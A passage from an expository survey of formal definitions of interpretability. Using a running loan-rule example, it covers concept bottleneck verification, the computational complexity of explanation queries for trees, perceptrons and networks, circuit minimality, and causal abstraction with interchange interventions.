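A square that commutes on a sample of inputs may not commute on others, so a complete check needs a table with one row for every possible input. The table for the loan rule has eight rows. For images of 100 black-or-white pixels, the table has 2¹⁰⁰ rows, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and checking a billion rows per second would take about 40 trillion years.

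Barbiero and colleagues shorten the table by replacing raw inputs with concepts. Suppose the lender's model takes a scanned form of 100 pixels as input, extracts the three facts from it, and computes its decision from those facts alone. This design is a concept bottleneck model. All forms with the same three facts get the same decision, so the table needs only eight rows.

Their bounded-verification theorem sets out what this shortcut requires. With D raw inputs, a person can verify the square in fewer than exp(D) steps if and only if:

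- a smaller number K of concepts keeps essentially all the information about the output, I(Y; C) ≈ I(Y; X), where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another;
- the other inputs add nothing once the concepts are fixed, I(Y; Xⱼ | C) = 0;
- the translation is sound, so that each of the model's concepts covers the same objects as the user's word for it. "Red" can become the Latin "rubrum" but not "unum", which means "one".

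The proof that these conditions are enough relies on counting, since K yes-or-no concepts have only 2ᴷ combinations. But the counting argument applies only once someone has established that the translation is sound. For the scanned form, this means knowing that the model's "low debt" unit comes on for exactly the images that a person would read as showing low debt, which is again a question about 2¹⁰⁰ images. With the theorem, checking how the model uses its concepts takes little work, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to check the concepts themselves.

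The "only if" half assumes that people check by filling in a table. Someone who could see the weights of two linear models with 100 inputs could compare the models in 101 steps, one for each weight and one for the constant, without using any concepts.

A square can also commute when the user has misunderstood the concepts. The loan rule treats income and low debt alike, so a user who confuses the two will still predict all eight decisions correctly. But that user would wrongly advise an applicant with a steady income and high debt to look for a steadier job. Barbiero and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut. To avoid it, developers can set the translation before training or test afterwards what each concept responds to.

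### The Standard Interpretable Model

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero et al., 2026) derives three premises from the user's fixed vocabulary and limited capacity to combine its terms. It expresses each premise as a symmetry, a condition that must hold under a certain kind of change.

The first premise is that each concept has the same meaning for the user and in the model. Any change to an object that raises the user's score for a concept must also raise the model's score, by any amount. The second premise is that the output depends only on shared concepts, so a change g that leaves them all unchanged must also leave the output unchanged. Formally, f(g·z) = f(z), where z is the input. For example, if an applicant moves to a new postcode and the three facts stay the same, the decision must stay the same.

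The third premise restricts the function that combines the concepts to a family that the user can reason about, which Barbiero and colleagues define by the changes that leave its members unaltered. A linear function, for example, equals the average of its values at equal distances on either side of any point:

f(c) = ½ [f(c + δ) + f(c − δ)]

The function c² fails because the average is c² + δ². The full loan rule would fail the third premise for the reader in the earlier example who can only use single-fact rules.

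Each symmetry gives a quantity that is zero when the model satisfies that symmetry. Developers can add these quantities to the training objective as penalties, or they can choose an architecture that makes violations impossible. In small experiments, a network trained with the penalty for the second symmetry at only one point satisfied the symmetry near that point and violated it elsewhere. A network that computed its output from the concept alone satisfied it everywhere.

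Agreement on concepts is harder to build in. The proof for the proposed architecture covers only pairs of examples in the training data, and all the language models in the paper rely on a training penalty instead. The paper also classifies linear models and decision trees as failing all three symmetries because they merely assume their inputs are concepts the user shares. This objection is fair when the inputs are pixels, but weak for Rudin's three-rule model, whose inputs are a person's age and number of past crimes.

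### Testing the claim about accuracy

Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of model design. Their main evidence comes from small language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in simple stories. Four of the models use 623 concepts, and three of these also have a residual, a component that can use information the concepts leave out. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so a lower value is better.

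| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Effect of changing a concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 4.21 million | lowest | not applicable |
| Concepts only | 4.92 million | more than 10 times the opaque model's | reference level |
| Concepts and unrestricted residual | 9.78 million | within a small factor of the opaque model's | about a third of the reference |
| Design based on Steerling, an existing concept-based model | 6.07 million | within a small factor of the opaque model's | weakest, though tested differently |
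| Concepts and isolated residual | 6.02 million | lowest of the four concept models | about two-thirds of the reference |

According to the abstract, the interpretable models match the opaque one, but according to the results section, residuals close most of the gap, not all of it. The best concept model also has 43% more parameters than the opaque model. All five models are tiny compared with current language models, so the experiment cannot show how large these drawbacks would be at full scale.

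The more serious difficulty is what the residual does. In its simplest form, the combined model is

f(z) = F(c(z)) + r(z)

where F is the readable part, c(z) are the concepts and r is the residual. The proposed design puts two conditions on r. Isolation means that the residual has no influence on how F learns, so switching it off leaves exactly the readable model that training would have produced without it. Consistency means that changing a concept shifts the full model's score by the same amount as it shifts F's. The architecture guarantees isolation, while training only encourages consistency.

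A points system for the loan rule can meet these conditions and still refuse applicants for a reason its points table doesn't show. The system gives 1 point for a steady income, 1 for low debt and 2 for a guarantor, and approves at 2 points, which reproduces all eight decisions. A residual then subtracts 1 point for certain postcodes. Switching it off recovers the original system, so isolation holds, and a guarantor still adds 2 points for everyone, so consistency holds. But an applicant with a steady income and low debt but no guarantor is now refused in those postcodes and approved elsewhere, which the second premise was supposed to prevent.

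The language models rely heavily on their residuals, which people can't read. With its residual switched off, the best concept model has a perplexity in the same range as that of the concepts-only model, so most of its advantage over that model comes from the residual.

The paper's own mathematics also predicts a cost. If Y is the correct output, Ŷ the readable part's prediction, C the concepts and Z the full input, then

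I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; C) ≤ I(Y; Z)

When the concepts omit useful information, a model that uses only those concepts cannot recover it, whatever its architecture. The trade-off remains for next-token prediction with 623 concepts, but it can disappear when the concepts are sufficient and the user can follow the best way of combining them, as may be true of predicting rearrest from age and past crimes.

Adding more concepts would reduce the loss but create other problems. These language models represent each token internally with 128 numbers. In principle, 623 finely graded concept scores could encode all 128, and then any output would depend "only on concepts". The 2025 paper discusses a related problem, leakage, in which a concept's score carries information about other concepts. Long lists are also hard to use. In Steerling-8B, a much larger language model with about 33,000 labelled concepts, predictions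 depended almost entirely on about 500 of them, even with its unlabelled concepts left out of the analysis. Keeping only the 16 most active concepts made the predictions worse.

It also matters who chooses the concepts. Rudin's examples use facts that courts and engineers had already recorded. The 623 concepts in the story models came from an automatic pipeline, and developers often have one model label concepts for another. Barbiero and colleagues tested three such labelling models by asking which of two images of a digit was redder. The models often got the order wrong, and two of them could change their answer when the images swapped places. The researchers recovered a perfect ranking from the model that made the most errors, without retraining it, by comparing its internal representation of each image with a series of examples already sorted by redness. This required knowing the correct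 order, which is harder to establish for a concept such as "creditworthy".

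## Interpretability as the computational cost of answering questions about a model

Barbiero and colleagues counted the steps a person needs to check a model, whereas Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) count the steps a computer needs to answer a question about one. Their paper, *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, calls one class of models more interpretable than another, for a given question, if the question is computationally easier to answer for models in the first class. They wanted to know whether mathematical proof could support common beliefs, such as that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks.

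### Questions about a decision

The models in the paper take n yes-or-no features and return a yes-or-no decision. An explainability query is a question about such a model and an input, which may leave some features open. The paper covers four:

- **Minimum change required:** would altering at most k features change the decision?
- **Minimum sufficient reason:** is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? A sufficient reason is a set of input features whose values alone fix the output, however one fills in the rest.
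- **Check sufficient reason:** is this particular set of features a sufficient reason?
- **Count completions:** given the values of some features, how many ways of filling in the others lead to a "yes"?

Suppose a loan applicant has a steady income and low debt but no guarantor. The rule approves everyone who has both an income and low debt, so those two facts are a sufficient reason. No single fact is enough, so the smallest sufficient reason has two features. Losing either the income or the low debt would turn the approval into a refusal, so the minimum change is one feature. If we know only that someone has a steady income, there are four completions, and the rule approves all except the one with neither low debt nor a guarantor.

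For an applicant with all three facts, income plus low debt is one sufficient reason and the guarantor alone is another. Logicians call both minimal, because removing any fact from either would leave it insufficient. Only the guarantor is minimum, meaning that no sufficient reason is smaller. A computer can find a minimal reason by starting with all the facts and dropping them one at a time, as long as the rest remain sufficient. If it drops the guarantor first, it ends with income and low debt. To be sure of finding the minimum, it may have to compare many combinations of facts.

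### Measuring the cost

Computer scientists classify questions by how quickly the work grows with the size of the input:

- P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size.
- NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a proof of "yes" in polynomial time, although finding the proof may take far longer.
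- coNP is the counterpart of NP for proofs of "no".
- Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, contains the questions that would be in NP if a computer could get the answer to any NP question instantly.
- #P contains questions about how many solutions there are, where an NP question asks only whether there is one.

A question is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every question in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Most computer scientists believe that NP and coNP are larger than P, that Σ₂ᵖ is larger than both, and that #P is harder still, but nobody has proved any of this. The comparisons below depend on these beliefs.

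Barceló and colleagues call a class of models C₁ strictly more c-interpretable than a class C₂ with respect to a query Q if Q is in complexity class K₁ for C₁ and hard for K₂ for C₂, where K₁ is strictly contained in K₂. They apply this definition to free binary decision diagrams (decision trees whose branches may rejoin), perceptrons (linear models that output "yes" when a weighted sum reaches a threshold), and multilayer perceptrons (neural networks with hidden layers).

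| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | P | P | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Count completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A lender could write the loan rule as a tree, as the points system from the previous section, or as either of the two networks. The rule has only eight possible inputs, so every query is trivial to answer in all four forms. The definition therefore can't rank single models. It compares how the computation needed to answer queries grows across a whole class of models.

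Most queries are easy to answer for perceptrons because a computer can rank the features by their contributions. In the points system, an applicant with all three facts has 4 points, including 2 for the guarantor, and needs 2 for approval. To overturn the approval with the fewest changes, a computer removes the largest contributions first. Removing the guarantor leaves 2 points, which is still enough. Removing the income as well leaves 1, so the minimum is two changes. To find the smallest sufficient reason, the computer keeps the largest contributions first, and the guarantor's 2 points are enough alone.

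In a network, the effect of one feature can depend on all the others, so the features can't be ranked by their separate effects. Barceló and colleagues prove that minimum change, the problem of finding the fewest inputs that must change to alter the output, is hard for networks by translating a known NP-complete problem, vertex cover, into it. An example of vertex cover is deciding whether k cameras, placed at junctions, are enough to put a camera on at least one end of every street in a city. One can quickly build a network that has an input for each junction and outputs 1 exactly when every street has a camera, because network units can imitate the logical operations AND, OR and NOT. With no cameras the output is 0, and the smallest number of inputs that would change it to 1 is the smallest number of cameras the city needs. A fast way of finding the minimum change for all networks would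 therefore also solve vertex cover quickly.

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reports a similar pattern for statements about what would have changed a decision. When the model is an arbitrary logical formula, checking several kinds of these explanations is coNP-complete and finding them is NP-hard. Some queries take only polynomial time for decision trees and monotonic functions. Rudin's monotonicity constraint, under which gaining a guarantor can never hurt, may therefore make a model easier for a computer to explain as well as for a person to follow.

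### Where the results depart from common belief

Every query is at least as hard to answer for neural networks as for the other models, as most people would expect. But finding a minimum sufficient reason is NP-complete even for ordinary decision trees. A person can find a sufficient reason in a tree by listing the answers along the path, but that list may be longer than necessary. Suppose a tree asks about income, then debt, and only then about a guarantor. For an applicant who meets all three conditions, the path includes income and debt, although the guarantor alone would be a sufficient reason.

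Counting completions is as hard for perceptrons as for networks. The proof starts from the problem of counting the sets of items that fit in a knapsack with a weight limit, which is like counting the applicants whose points stay below a threshold. But counting is equally hard for perceptrons and networks only when the count must be exact and the weights can be very large. If the weights are small whole numbers, as on many scorecards, the count takes polynomial time for a perceptron and is still #P-complete for a network. An efficient algorithm can also approximate the count for any perceptron, but under standard assumptions none can for networks.

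Counting is computationally easier for trees, and finding minimum sufficient reasons is easier for linear models. Lipton concluded that the ranking of linear models and deep networks depends on the definition of "interpretable", but even with the definition fixed, the ranking of linear models and trees depends on the query.

The classes in the table do not distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, because the queries are already hard for networks with only a few layers. Barceló and colleagues therefore turn to parameterized complexity, which treats one part of the input, such as the number of permitted changes k, as a separate, usually small quantity. Solving the camera problem takes time proportional to 2ᵏ times the size of the map, which is manageable when k is small. For some other NP-complete problems, researchers believe a small k does not reduce the running time as much.

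On this finer scale, minimum change is strictly easier for networks with 3t + 3 layers than for networks with 9t + 27 layers, for every t ≥ 1. For example, it is easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36. The proof limits the number of digits in each weight and assumes that a certain hierarchy of complexity classes doesn't collapse. The result supports the belief that depth makes networks harder to interpret, but only for this one query and for large differences in depth.

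### Inputs that never occur

A sufficient reason has to hold for every completion, including ones that no real case would match. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) adds a second model that classifies inputs as realistic or unrealistic, and ignores the unrealistic ones. Suppose the lender records "low debt" only for people with a steady income. For the applicant with an income, low debt and no guarantor, low debt is then a sufficient reason by itself, because the only completions that lead to a refusal combine low debt with no steady income, and these never occur.

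The shorter explanation can be much harder to compute. Recognising realistic inputs is often harder than the original task, so the second model, which detects them, may have to be a neural network. Answering the queries then becomes as hard as explaining a network. With a network as the detector, minimum change goes from P to NP-complete for both trees and perceptrons, and minimum sufficient reason becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete for both. The minimum-change query is no longer easy for perceptrons even when the detector is another perceptron. Adding a tree detector to a decision tree does not move the queries to a harder class. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that any real detector only approximately identifies the inputs of interest.

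Excluding unrealistic inputs can also hide what a person most needs to know. In the corridor, "the coin is in cell 5" is a sufficient reason for the coin-seeking policy to step right, whereas the always-right policy has an empty sufficient reason because it steps right wherever the coin is. If the detector accepts only situations seen in training, the coin is always in cell 5. Both policies then step right on every accepted input, so both have an empty sufficient reason and the query can't distinguish them.

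### Combining simple models

Many practical systems use an ensemble, which combines the votes of several models. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows that an ensemble of decision trees belongs to the same complexity classes as a neural network on all four queries in the table. The queries stay hard even when every tree has a fixed maximum size.

Reducing the number of trees does help. With a fixed number k of trees that have at most m leaves each, the algorithms take time on the order of mᵏ for every query in the table except minimum sufficient reason, which is hard even for a single tree. Three trees with 100 leaves each give a million combinations of leaves, while twenty trees with 8 leaves each give about 10¹⁸. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones. That is good advice for computing explanations,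 but deep trees may be harder for a person to read.

Answering questions about a pair of linear models can be intractable, even if a person could read each one separately. One model can test whether a sum is at least some target and the other whether it is at most the target, so together they can test whether the sum equals the target. Deciding whether some of a given set of numbers add up to an exact target is NP-complete.

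Additive models, like the insurance model of Laub and colleagues, add up a separate contribution from each factor. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, find that the difficulty of answering questions about these models depends on what values the factors can take. If each factor has a short list of possible values, minimum change and minimum sufficient reason are in P, even when a neural network computes each contribution. If the values are continuous, both queries remain in P when the contributions are smooth curves called splines, but become hard when neural networks compute them. The algorithm needs the highest and lowest contribution of each factor. A computer can find these by going through a list or by using calculus on a spline, but it can't find them efficiently for an arbitrary network. The analysis leaves out contributions from pairs of factors, which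 the insurance model includes.

The complexity of explaining a prediction also depends on whether the model predicts a number or a decision. Shapley values divide a prediction among the features by averaging what each one adds. Computing them takes polynomial time for a spline model that predicts a number, but is #P-complete once a threshold turns the number into a yes or no. As practical remedies, Bassan and colleagues suggest grouping continuous values into bands and rounding the model's coefficients.

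Bands can make some questions harder. When a spline model has continuous inputs, a computer can find out whether a factor ever matters by checking whether its contribution is always zero. With listed values, a nonzero contribution may still never change a decision. If some postcodes earned half a point in the loan system, for example, that half point would have no effect on decisions because all the other totals are whole numbers. The computer therefore has to check whether the factor moves any combination of values across the threshold, which is coNP-complete.

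### A language for questions

The ranking of models depends on the questions, so it matters which questions people can ask. In *EXPLAINER*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) propose that users write their questions in a formal language, as they would query a database, so that researchers don't have to design an algorithm for each one. They first examine FOIL, an earlier language that some of them helped create, and find it too weak in some ways and too powerful in others.

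FOIL can express minimal sufficient reasons but not minimum ones, because it can express that one set of features contains another but cannot, in general, compare their sizes. The proof uses models that approve when all the features in at least one of two blocks are present. The loan rule has this form, with income and low debt in one block and the guarantor in the other. For any given FOIL formula, there are blocks so large that the formula cannot distinguish two of equal size from two that differ in size by one feature. FOIL is also too powerful, because for every level of the polynomial hierarchy it can express a question that is hard for that level even on decision trees. Whether trees count as interpretable under the definition of Barceló and colleagues thus depends on which questions are allowed.

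Their new language, ExplAIner, adds a way to compare the number of features in two sets and limits how a user can combine statements. A computer can answer any fixed question in ExplAIner with a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. This guarantee covers models for which a computer can quickly check whether all completions get the same decision. Decision trees meet this condition, but neural networks in general appear not to, based on the table. Arenas and colleagues accept running times beyond polynomial because many explanation tasks inherently require heavy computation, and because SAT solvers have succeeded on tree-based models of moderate size.

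### Finding a circuit

Researchers can also ask which internal parts of a network produce a certain behaviour. They call such a set of parts a circuit and usually prefer small ones. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four meanings of "small" using a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components. Component v₁ outputs x₂; v₂ and v₃ output x₁; v₄ and v₅ output 1 when the inputs differ; and v₆ always outputs 0. The network outputs 1 when an odd number of components output 1, so its output always equals x₂. A circuit is faithful here if it gives the same output as the network on every input.

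| Kind of minimal circuit | What makes it minimal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its components breaks it | v₁ to v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

Quasi-minimal circuits, the weakest kind, take by far the least computation to find. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, who introduced them, find one by binary search, and the number of faithfulness checks grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. Hadad and colleagues prove that repeated passes through the components find a locally minimal circuit, but the number of checks can grow with the square of the network's size. For a network with a million components, binary search needs roughly 20 checks, while repeated passes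 can need as many as a trillion. Each check can itself take a lot of computation if it has to prove that the circuit and the network agree over a continuous range of inputs.

Adding a feature to a sufficient reason always leaves it sufficient, so if no single feature can be removed, no group of features can be removed either. This makes sufficient reasons easier to handle than circuits, where adding a component can make a faithful circuit unfaithful. In the toy network, v₁ alone is faithful, v₁ with v₂ is not, and v₁, v₂ and v₃ together are. A search that removes one component at a time can therefore stop at all three components and miss the circuit containing only v₁.

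### Cost to the computer and cost to the reader

Most of these results describe the worst case. The camera network is artificial, and a network trained on loan data might be much easier to query. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this and call for analyses that identify what makes a class of models difficult in practice. The later work on the number of trees and the range of input values provides some of this analysis.

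The restriction to yes-or-no features is less serious. Barceló and colleagues defend it as a cleaner setting that still covers several practical cases, and the paper on ensembles extends its findings to numerical inputs and more than two outputs. Additive models are the known exception, since the computation needed to answer questions about them depends on the kind of input.

A harder objection to answer is that the computation needed to find an explanation doesn't measure how hard the explanation is to understand. Suppose a linear model has 10,000 features with equal weights and says "yes" when at least 5,000 are present. For an input with all of them, a computer finds a minimum sufficient reason almost at once, but the reason lists 5,000 features, which is too many for a person to read. Conversely, a computer might search a neural network for years and return only "the applicant has a guarantor".

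Barceló and colleagues reply that they do not claim to have found the right definition. They say they study how far a formal notion agrees with popular beliefs about a subjective one, and they note that the result depends on which queries are chosen. This is a fair defence of the 2020 paper, but some later work is less cautious. The paper on ensembles distinguishes computational interpretability from human understanding, yet still calls a model "uninterpretable" when its explanations take a lot of computation.

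The amount of computation required affects people who need to check an explanation. Suppose a lender's model uses 30 yes-or-no facts, and the lender claims that three of them were enough for a refusal. Testing every combination of the other 27 would take 2²⁷ runs of the model, or about 134 million. For a decision tree or a points system, a computer can check the claim without testing every combination, but no efficient method is known for neural networks in general. Some researchers similarly assess reinforcement learning agents by how long a computer takes to verify a policy.

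## Interpretability as a faithful account of the internal mechanism

A lender could prove that three facts about an applicant were enough for a neural network to refuse a loan without knowing how the network reached that decision. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how networks work internally. For them, interpreting a network means finding a simpler algorithm that the network actually carries out. An algorithm that only gives the same outputs doesn't qualify, because the network may compute them differently.

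Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give this idea a mathematical form. They note that anyone who can inspect a network's weights and activations (the values of its units) already has a complete and accurate causal account of it, but that this account explains little about the principles behind the network's behaviour. A description of the behaviour alone omits how the network produces it. They therefore look for a description between these two levels, and ask when an algorithm that people can follow is a faithful description of the network.

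### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of variables, the values each variable can take, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a function that computes its value from those of other variables. The loan rule becomes a causal model with three inputs, a decision and one intermediate variable, A, for "income and low debt":

A = income AND low debt

decision = A OR guarantor

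This is a hypothesis about how the lender's network works. The two loan networks are causal models too, with a variable for every input, hidden unit and output.

A hard intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of what its mechanism would have computed. For an applicant with none of the three facts, the model computes A = 0 and refuses the application. If someone sets A to 1 and leaves the inputs unchanged, the model approves it. No real applicant produces these inputs together with A = 1, so the resulting decision could never be observed in ordinary applications.

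Geiger and colleagues also allow interventions that modify a mechanism instead of replacing it, such as one that reverses whatever the mechanism would have computed. They need these because a network often spreads one concept over many units, each of which also helps represent other concepts. Fixing a whole unit's value would then disturb several concepts.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

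To claim that a network carries out an algorithm, a researcher has to state which parts of the network correspond to which variables of the algorithm. An alignment map assigns each variable of the algorithm its own group of network variables and puts any others in a leftover group. It also includes a function for each variable of the algorithm that translates the values of its group into values of that variable. For Network 1, the natural map matches A with the hidden unit for "income and low debt", matches inputs with inputs and output with decision, and puts the hidden unit for "guarantor" in the leftover group.

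The translation functions combine into τ, which turns a complete state of the network into a complete state of the algorithm. They also determine ω, which turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. If L is the network and H the algorithm, H is a constructive abstraction of L when, for every intervention i that ω can translate,

τ(Solve(Lᵢ)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

Here Solve(Lᵢ) is the state the network reaches after intervention i. A researcher can either intervene on the network, let it run and translate the resulting state, or translate the intervention first and run the algorithm with it. Both routes must lead to the same state. The commuting square of Barbiero and colleagues has the same form, but it only compares outputs across inputs, while this equation also covers changes to internal variables.

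Geiger and colleagues show that every alignment breaks down into three operations. Marginalization drops variables and connects their causes directly to their effects. Variable merge combines several variables into one. Value merge treats different values as the same, so thousands of slightly different activations can all count as "true". Network 1 needs only marginalization, because dropping its "guarantor" unit leaves a decision that depends on A and the guarantor input, as in the hypothesis.

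### Interchange interventions

A researcher who fixes activations at arbitrary values may not know what those values represent in the network. An interchange intervention avoids this by copying values that the network produces. The researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and records the value of the chosen part. The researcher then runs the network on a second input, the base, with that part fixed at the recorded value, makes the same swap in the algorithm, and compares the algorithm's output with the network's.

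With this method, the researcher only has to choose the groups and the translation of the inputs, because the algorithm's value on each source input determines what the copied activations mean. If two inputs produce the same activations in a group but different values of the algorithm's variable, no consistent translation exists and the abstraction fails.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output:

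IIA = E[1(output of Lᵢ, translated = output of H_ω(i))]

The indicator 1(...) equals 1 when the outputs agree and 0 when they differ, and E averages it over a chosen distribution of interventions. If every base is its own source, the swaps change nothing and the score reduces to agreement on outputs. Exact abstraction either holds or fails, so researchers use scores like this one to measure how closely an algorithm matches the model.

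Geiger and colleagues demonstrate the method on a task with two pairs of shapes, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm for this task stores whether the first pair matches in one variable and whether the second pair matches in another, then compares the two. Each of the four positions can hold one of three shapes, which gives 81 inputs. The researchers designed a network's weights by hand to carry out this algorithm. The network and the algorithm agreed on all 6,561 pairings of a base input with one source input and all 531,441 combinations of a base input with two source inputs.

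When they trained a network on the same task instead, they couldn't tell from its weights whether it used the algorithm. They then used distributed alignment search to find a rotation of the hidden layer under which the algorithm was an abstraction of the network. A simpler example from the paper shows why a rotation can help. Two hidden units hold two input values in mixed form, as if the axes of a graph had been turned by 20 degrees, and turning the axes back gives each value its own variable. Geiger and colleagues also permit more complicated translations, because they don't want to assume that rotations will always be enough. However, other researchers have proved that abstraction becomes trivial when the translations are unrestricted.

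### The test on the two loan networks

Suppose the base is the applicant with none of the three facts, and the source is an applicant with only a guarantor. Under the hypothesis, A is 0 for the source, because a guarantor has no effect on A. Copying this 0 into the base changes nothing, so the decision should stay "refuse".

In Network 1, the unit for "income and low debt" is also 0 for the source. After the copy, both hidden units are 0 and the network refuses, as the hypothesis predicts.

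Network 2 has no unit for A. Its units for "income or guarantor" and "low debt or guarantor" are both 1 for the source, so if the researcher treats the whole hidden layer as A and copies it, the network approves. Copying only "income or guarantor" happens to give the right answer here, because the other unit stays at 0. The same copy fails for a base with only low debt and a source with only a steady income, because it leaves both units at 1 and the network approves, while the hypothesis still predicts a refusal. Copying only "low debt or guarantor" fails when that base and source are swapped.

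The hypothesis fails for Network 2 under any translation of its hidden layer, because the layer lacks the information needed to recover A. Both hidden units are 1 for an applicant with an income and low debt, for whom A is 1, and also for an applicant with only a guarantor, for whom A is 0.

Eight possible bases and eight possible sources give 64 swaps, and the hypothesis predicts that 12 of them will change the base's decision. The table gives the scores for each choice of what to treat as A. The last row is for a version of Network 2 with a spare unit that computes A correctly but has no connection to the output.

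| Part treated as A | Agreement on all 64 swaps | Agreement on the 12 that should change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1, "income and low debt" | 64 (100%) | 12 |
| Network 2, both hidden units | 40 (63%) | 9 |
| Network 2, either hidden unit alone | 44 (69%) | 4 |
| Network 2, spare unit | 52 (81%) | 0 |

The spare unit has no effect on any decision, yet it scores 81% because most swaps should leave the decision unchanged. An accuracy of 80% can therefore be no evidence that a network uses a variable. A useful test needs many swaps that should change the output.

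The hypothesis is thus a faithful account only of Network 1. Network 2 uses a different algorithm, which computes "income or guarantor" and "low debt or guarantor" and approves when both are true. That algorithm doesn't fit Network 1, whose hidden units are 0 for all three refused applicants, even though one of them has an income.

Two systems with identical behaviour can thus receive different interpretations, which is impossible under a purely behavioural definition. Geiger and colleagues likewise object that methods such as LIME reveal nothing meaningful about the causal steps between input and output. LIME is a popular method that explains a decision by fitting a simple model to a network's outputs on similar inputs. It gives the same explanation for models that behave identically, which people have presented as an advantage.

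A loan applicant has little reason to care about the difference, since both networks would make the same decision, but it may matter a great deal to an engineer who wants to alter the network. Suppose the hidden units read scanned forms directly, with no separate guarantor input to blank out, and the lender stopped accepting guarantors. In Network 1, the engineer could hold the "guarantor" unit at 0 and change nothing else. In Network 2, holding either unit at a fixed value would not work. For example, with "income or guarantor" held at 1, the network would approve anyone with low debt or a guarantor.

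Swaps can only copy values that some input produces, so the choice of inputs limits what they can reveal. A corridor agent might have a unit for "the coin is to the right". If every base and source input comes from training, where the coin is always in cell 5, the unit always has the same value and swapping it has no effect. The researcher needs a source input with the coin on the left to test whether the unit affects the agent's actions.

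### Patching, circuits, autoencoders and steering

Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction to describe many existing methods in one language. They propose using "activation patching" as a synonym for "interchange intervention", which means copying activations from one run of a network into another. Some researchers use "activation patching" more broadly, for example to include replacing activations with zeros or averages.

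The causal model corresponding to a circuit has only three variables: the input, the output, and a switch that disables every connection outside the circuit. A successful test shows that the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour. However, the causal model has no variables for the intermediate steps, so it can't represent the algorithm that the circuit carries out.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. This translation into new variables is approximate rather than exact, because in practice the autoencoder never rebuilds the activations perfectly. Researchers still have to match the features to the variables of an algorithm.

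Steering changes activations, often by adding a fixed vector, to push a model's outputs in a chosen direction. It can create activations that no input would produce. Geiger and colleagues can represent steering as an abstraction by defining ω on steering interventions instead of swaps, but they warn that this may reveal how to control a network without revealing how it reasons.

They have a similar reservation about probes, small models trained to read a concept from activations. A probe would find A in the spare unit of Network 2, even though the network never uses that unit.

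### Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field by four conditions that its explanations of neural networks must meet. They must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. These conditions determine which explanations belong to the field, whereas causal abstraction offers a way to test them.

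A model-level explanation covers the neural network itself, not the larger system of prompts, tools, rules for choosing words and other models that may surround it. This excludes explaining a system by reading its chain of thought, the text a language model writes on the way to an answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the restriction reflects how the field happened to develop. It is also limiting, because people usually deal with systems, and several interacting agents may together do things that nobody could explain by analysing each one.

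An ontic explanation refers to things that exist in the network, whereas an epistemic explanation may use convenient fictions to help someone understand or predict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of research that explains networks through a hypothesised measure of their circuits' efficiency. The explanation "the network first checks income and debt together" would be ontic for Network 1 but a fiction for Network 2, even though it correctly predicts every decision Network 2 makes.

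A causal-mechanistic explanation follows the process step by step from cause to effect and leaves no gaps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast it with three other kinds, which the loan rule can illustrate:

- A statistical explanation cites a factor that changes the probability of an outcome. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the network approves 5 in 8 overall and 3 in 4 of those with a steady income.
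- A telic explanation cites a purpose, such as protecting the lender from bad debts.
- A nomological explanation cites a general law, such as a supposed tendency of trained networks to settle on simple rules.

All three could be true, but none of them describes what happens between an application and a decision.

An explanation is falsifiable if some possible observation could prove it wrong. The claim that a certain unit computes A is falsifiable because it predicts the result of each of 64 swaps, any of which could contradict it. The claim that "the network has a feel for creditworthiness" is not falsifiable unless someone adds what it implies for particular experiments. Neural networks are unusually well suited to such tests because, as Geiger and colleagues point out, researchers can precisely measure and change every variable in a network, which nobody can do with the weather, a brain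 or an economy.

### Explanatory faithfulness

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful, over some distribution of inputs, to the extent that its intermediate values closely match the model's activations at each layer. The hypothesis about A is behaviourally faithful to both loan networks but explanatorily faithful only to Network 1.

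This notion of interpretability rests on the Explanatory View, according to which a network that generalises beyond its training data contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour. Its proponents call the ideal version of this explanation the "ur-explanation", and consider other explanations faithful to the extent that they match it. They also argue that the ur-explanation is unique, although other researchers have found many valid explanations for a single network.

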